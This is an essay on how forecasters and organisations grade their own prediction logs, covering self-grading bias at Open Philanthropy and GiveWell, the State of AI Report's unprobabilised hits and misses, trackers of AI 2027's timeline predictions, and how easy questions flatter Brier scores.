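Forecasting may also change people's opinions. *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) describes an experiment in which Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes randomly assigned people to a forecasting tournament or to a group that made no forecasts. The forecasters predicted, for example, whether President Trump would announce a withdrawal from the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement in his first 100 days. By the end, they held more moderate political views. They also thought the other side was less extreme, according to Good Judgment.

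The researchers' summary in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) suggests why forecasting might moderate people's views. Forecasters who believe that a president will start a ruinous trade war, or will save American factories, have to turn that belief into probabilities. Doing so may moderate their views before they receive any score, and Harford cites studies in which people became more moderate after trying to explain how a policy works. The experiment compared the whole tournament with no forecasting, so it can't separate the effect of writing probabilities from the effect of scores. Moderate opinions also aren't necessarily accurate, since the truth about AI risk could lie at either extreme.

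### Funders that grade themselves

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, asks its staff to predict what will happen if it makes a grant. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the log, which held 2,850 predictions. By March 2022, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 of them true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than chance. It breaks down as follows:

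0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (discrimination) + 0.250 (outcome variability) = 0.217

Calibration was good, but discrimination was low. Staff typically spent seconds or minutes on a forecast, and Prieto thinks better discrimination would have taken much more time. The main exception to the good calibration was among events given more than a 90% chance, which happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight such predictions, but if each had a 90% chance, three or more misses would occur less than 4% of the time.

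At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a prediction about a grant usually also graded it, since she was in contact with the grantee. She might interpret an ambiguous result in her own favor without meaning to. She could also influence the outcome of some predictions, such as an 80% forecast that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant.

The log also had no true-or-false verdict for 602 of the predictions that had come due, often because staff were waiting until they reviewed the grant for renewal. If those predictions had averaged a Brier score of 0.29, the overall score would have been 0.25, the same as always answering 50%. They may well have scored better than 0.29, but Prieto warns against treating the graded predictions as a random sample.

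Predictions about distant events were about as accurate as those about near ones, but this may not hold for AI timelines. Prieto suggests that staff may have avoided long-range questions that looked too hard to predict. Few of their predictions reached decades ahead.

Forecasters who grade themselves may also fail to do the analysis needed to resolve their forecasts on time. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends grants, reports this problem in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). In January 2022, its staff gave a 60% chance that their estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then they had too little new data to update the estimate. Of the staff's 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, 198 had resolved, and these were slightly too extreme. Events the staff thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than predicted,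 and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often.

The staff learned from these delays that they and their grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. A calibration curve built only from the resolved forecasts would not have shown this.

### Hits and misses without probabilities

The annual State of AI Report closes with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its writers grade them in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The writers keep the original wording and publish a reason for each verdict, so readers can dispute it. But they don't attach probabilities to the predictions, so nobody can tell from these results whether they are well calibrated.

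| If the writers had given each prediction | Expected hits out of 69 | 33 hits would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | Underconfidence |
| 48% | 33 | Good calibration |
| 80% | 55 | Overconfidence |

The writers say they prefer bold predictions about unlikely events, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but be uninformative. That is a fair defence of a 48% hit rate, but it also makes stating a probability more necessary, since a forecaster who predicts an unlikely event may think it has a 20% chance or a 70% chance.

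The 13 partial verdicts make the hit rate more uncertain. It is 48% if they count as misses, 57% if they earn half credit and 67% if they count as hits. For the ten predictions made in 2025, the range is 20% to 70%. The results by topic are even less certain. Predictions about industry scored 75% and those about investment scored 38%, but there were only four investment predictions, so changing one from a miss to a hit would add 25 points.

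Many of the missed predictions were too early. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They graded this a miss in 2019, though chips were central to American export controls by 2022. They were right to be strict, especially for anyone using the log to judge AI timelines, where forecasters mainly have to get the date right.

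### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, which its co-authors grade. In February 2026 they estimated that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In their update for the second quarter of 2026, they put the figure at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the co-authors had dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. The scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench by then, and the best actual score was 74.5%. Leaving out old predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace of progress, but a calibration record has to include them. Other changes made progress look further behind the scenario, such as the co-authors' lower estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research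 when the scenario began.

They also aim to revise their timelines each quarter. One milestone is an "automated coder", AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so it will be hard to say exactly when this happens. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

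The co-authors do publish the assumptions behind their dates, and some of these can be checked sooner. In a simple version of their model, Kokotajlo's median assumptions are that AI currently doubles engineers' coding speed, that the gain (the speed multiple minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

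5 months × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

If he is right, engineers should be working at about five times normal speed after ten months. People could check this well before the milestone if they had a better measurement than now exists. A METR study estimated the current speed at 1.04 to 1.2 times normal, though METR thought that was too low. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about four times normal in an internal survey.

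The latest update also says the dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which the co-authors admit they hadn't made clear before. So readers can't be sure how much of a change from an earlier forecast reflects new evidence. If a government slows AI development, nobody will be able to score the dates directly.

A person with no connection to the co-authors runs a tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario. AI agents gather evidence each week, and the owner approves every status change. Each prediction's page shows the original claim, the evidence for and against it, and a history of updates. In one published tally, the owner rated 14 predictions confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable.

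That puts 27 of the 53, or 51%, in the three favourable categories. Without those that are emerging or not yet testable, it is 27 of 31, or 87%. Neither figure measures calibration, since the tracker has no probabilities. It also has no category for failed predictions, so one that missed its date can stay "behind" indefinitely. The tracker's owner is independent of the co-authors but not neutral, and says one aim is to create a sense of urgency about safety.

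### How easy questions flatter a score

A forecaster who chooses her own questions can improve her average score without forecasting any better. Suppose she answers 20 hard questions about next year's AI benchmarks and correctly gives the likelier answer to each a 70% chance, so her expected Brier score is 0.21. She then adds 80 easy questions, such as whether any country will ban all AI research this year, and correctly gives the likelier answer to each a 98% chance. Her expected score on those is about 0.02, which lowers her overall average to about 0.06.

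(20 × 0.21 + 80 × 0.02) / 100 ≈ 0.06

A forecaster can lower her average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.06 by adding easy questions to her log, even if she knows no more about benchmarks than before. Comparing her forecasts with a simple baseline, which assigns 50% to every hard question and 98% to every easy one, corrects for this. She beats the baseline by 0.04 on each hard question and only matches it on the easy ones, so adding easy questions doesn't increase her lead.

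Easy questions can also hide overconfidence. If she had said 90% on the hard questions, the miscalibration term would be 0.04 for those questions but only 0.008 for all 100. Tetlock and Mellers expect managers to inflate accuracy scores with easy questions or by reclassifying errors as "almost right". They compare this to H. J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company.

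### What an informative log needs

A log entry might give a 70% chance that, by the end of 2027, METR will publish a time horizon above 200 hours, at a 50% success rate, for a publicly released model. This entry has a probability and a deadline, but the log's owner should settle several other matters before starting.

- The criteria should name the source that will decide the question, and what happens if METR changes its test or stops publishing. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, warns that even when an old forecast is precise, the information needed to judge it can be hard to find.
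- She should keep every forecast, including revised and cancelled ones. If she moves from 70% to 40% in June, both numbers belong in the log with their dates.
- Someone else should decide the outcomes, preferably without seeing her probabilities. Mandel and Barnes used two outside experts, who agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both of them coded. About a fifth of the analysts' numerical forecasts still had no clear outcome.
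- She needs enough questions. Even if she is perfectly calibrated and gives 100 independent events a 70% chance, the share that happens will usually fall anywhere between 61% and 79%.
- She should record a baseline forecast at the same time as her own, such as an extension of the current trend. If she chooses it after the results are in, she can pick one that is easy to beat.

A forecaster can learn from a prediction log that she keeps private. Publishing it lets other people check her work, and a copy that she can't edit lets them see whether she has changed any entries later.

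### Does publicity improve accuracy?

No published study appears to isolate the effect of publicity on forecasting accuracy. Tetlock and Kim compared anonymous predictions with ones that people had to justify, but did not publish a running record of anyone's scores. The Good Judgment Project varied what forecasters were held accountable for, but not whether the public could see their results. Comparisons of named and anonymous economic forecasts have produced conflicting results, and they involve different surveys as well as different incentives.

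We also can't learn much by comparing people who publish their logs with people who don't. Accurate forecasters have more reason to publish, so the people who publish would look more accurate even if publishing had no effect. People may also stop publishing after a bad year.

An experiment could separate the effect of scoring from that of publicity by randomly assigning forecasters to keep a private unscored log, a private scored log or a public scored log. Comparing the two private groups would show the effect of scoring, and comparing the two scored groups would show the effect of publicity. But publicity might both make people work harder and tempt them to exaggerate, and these effects could cancel out in their average scores.
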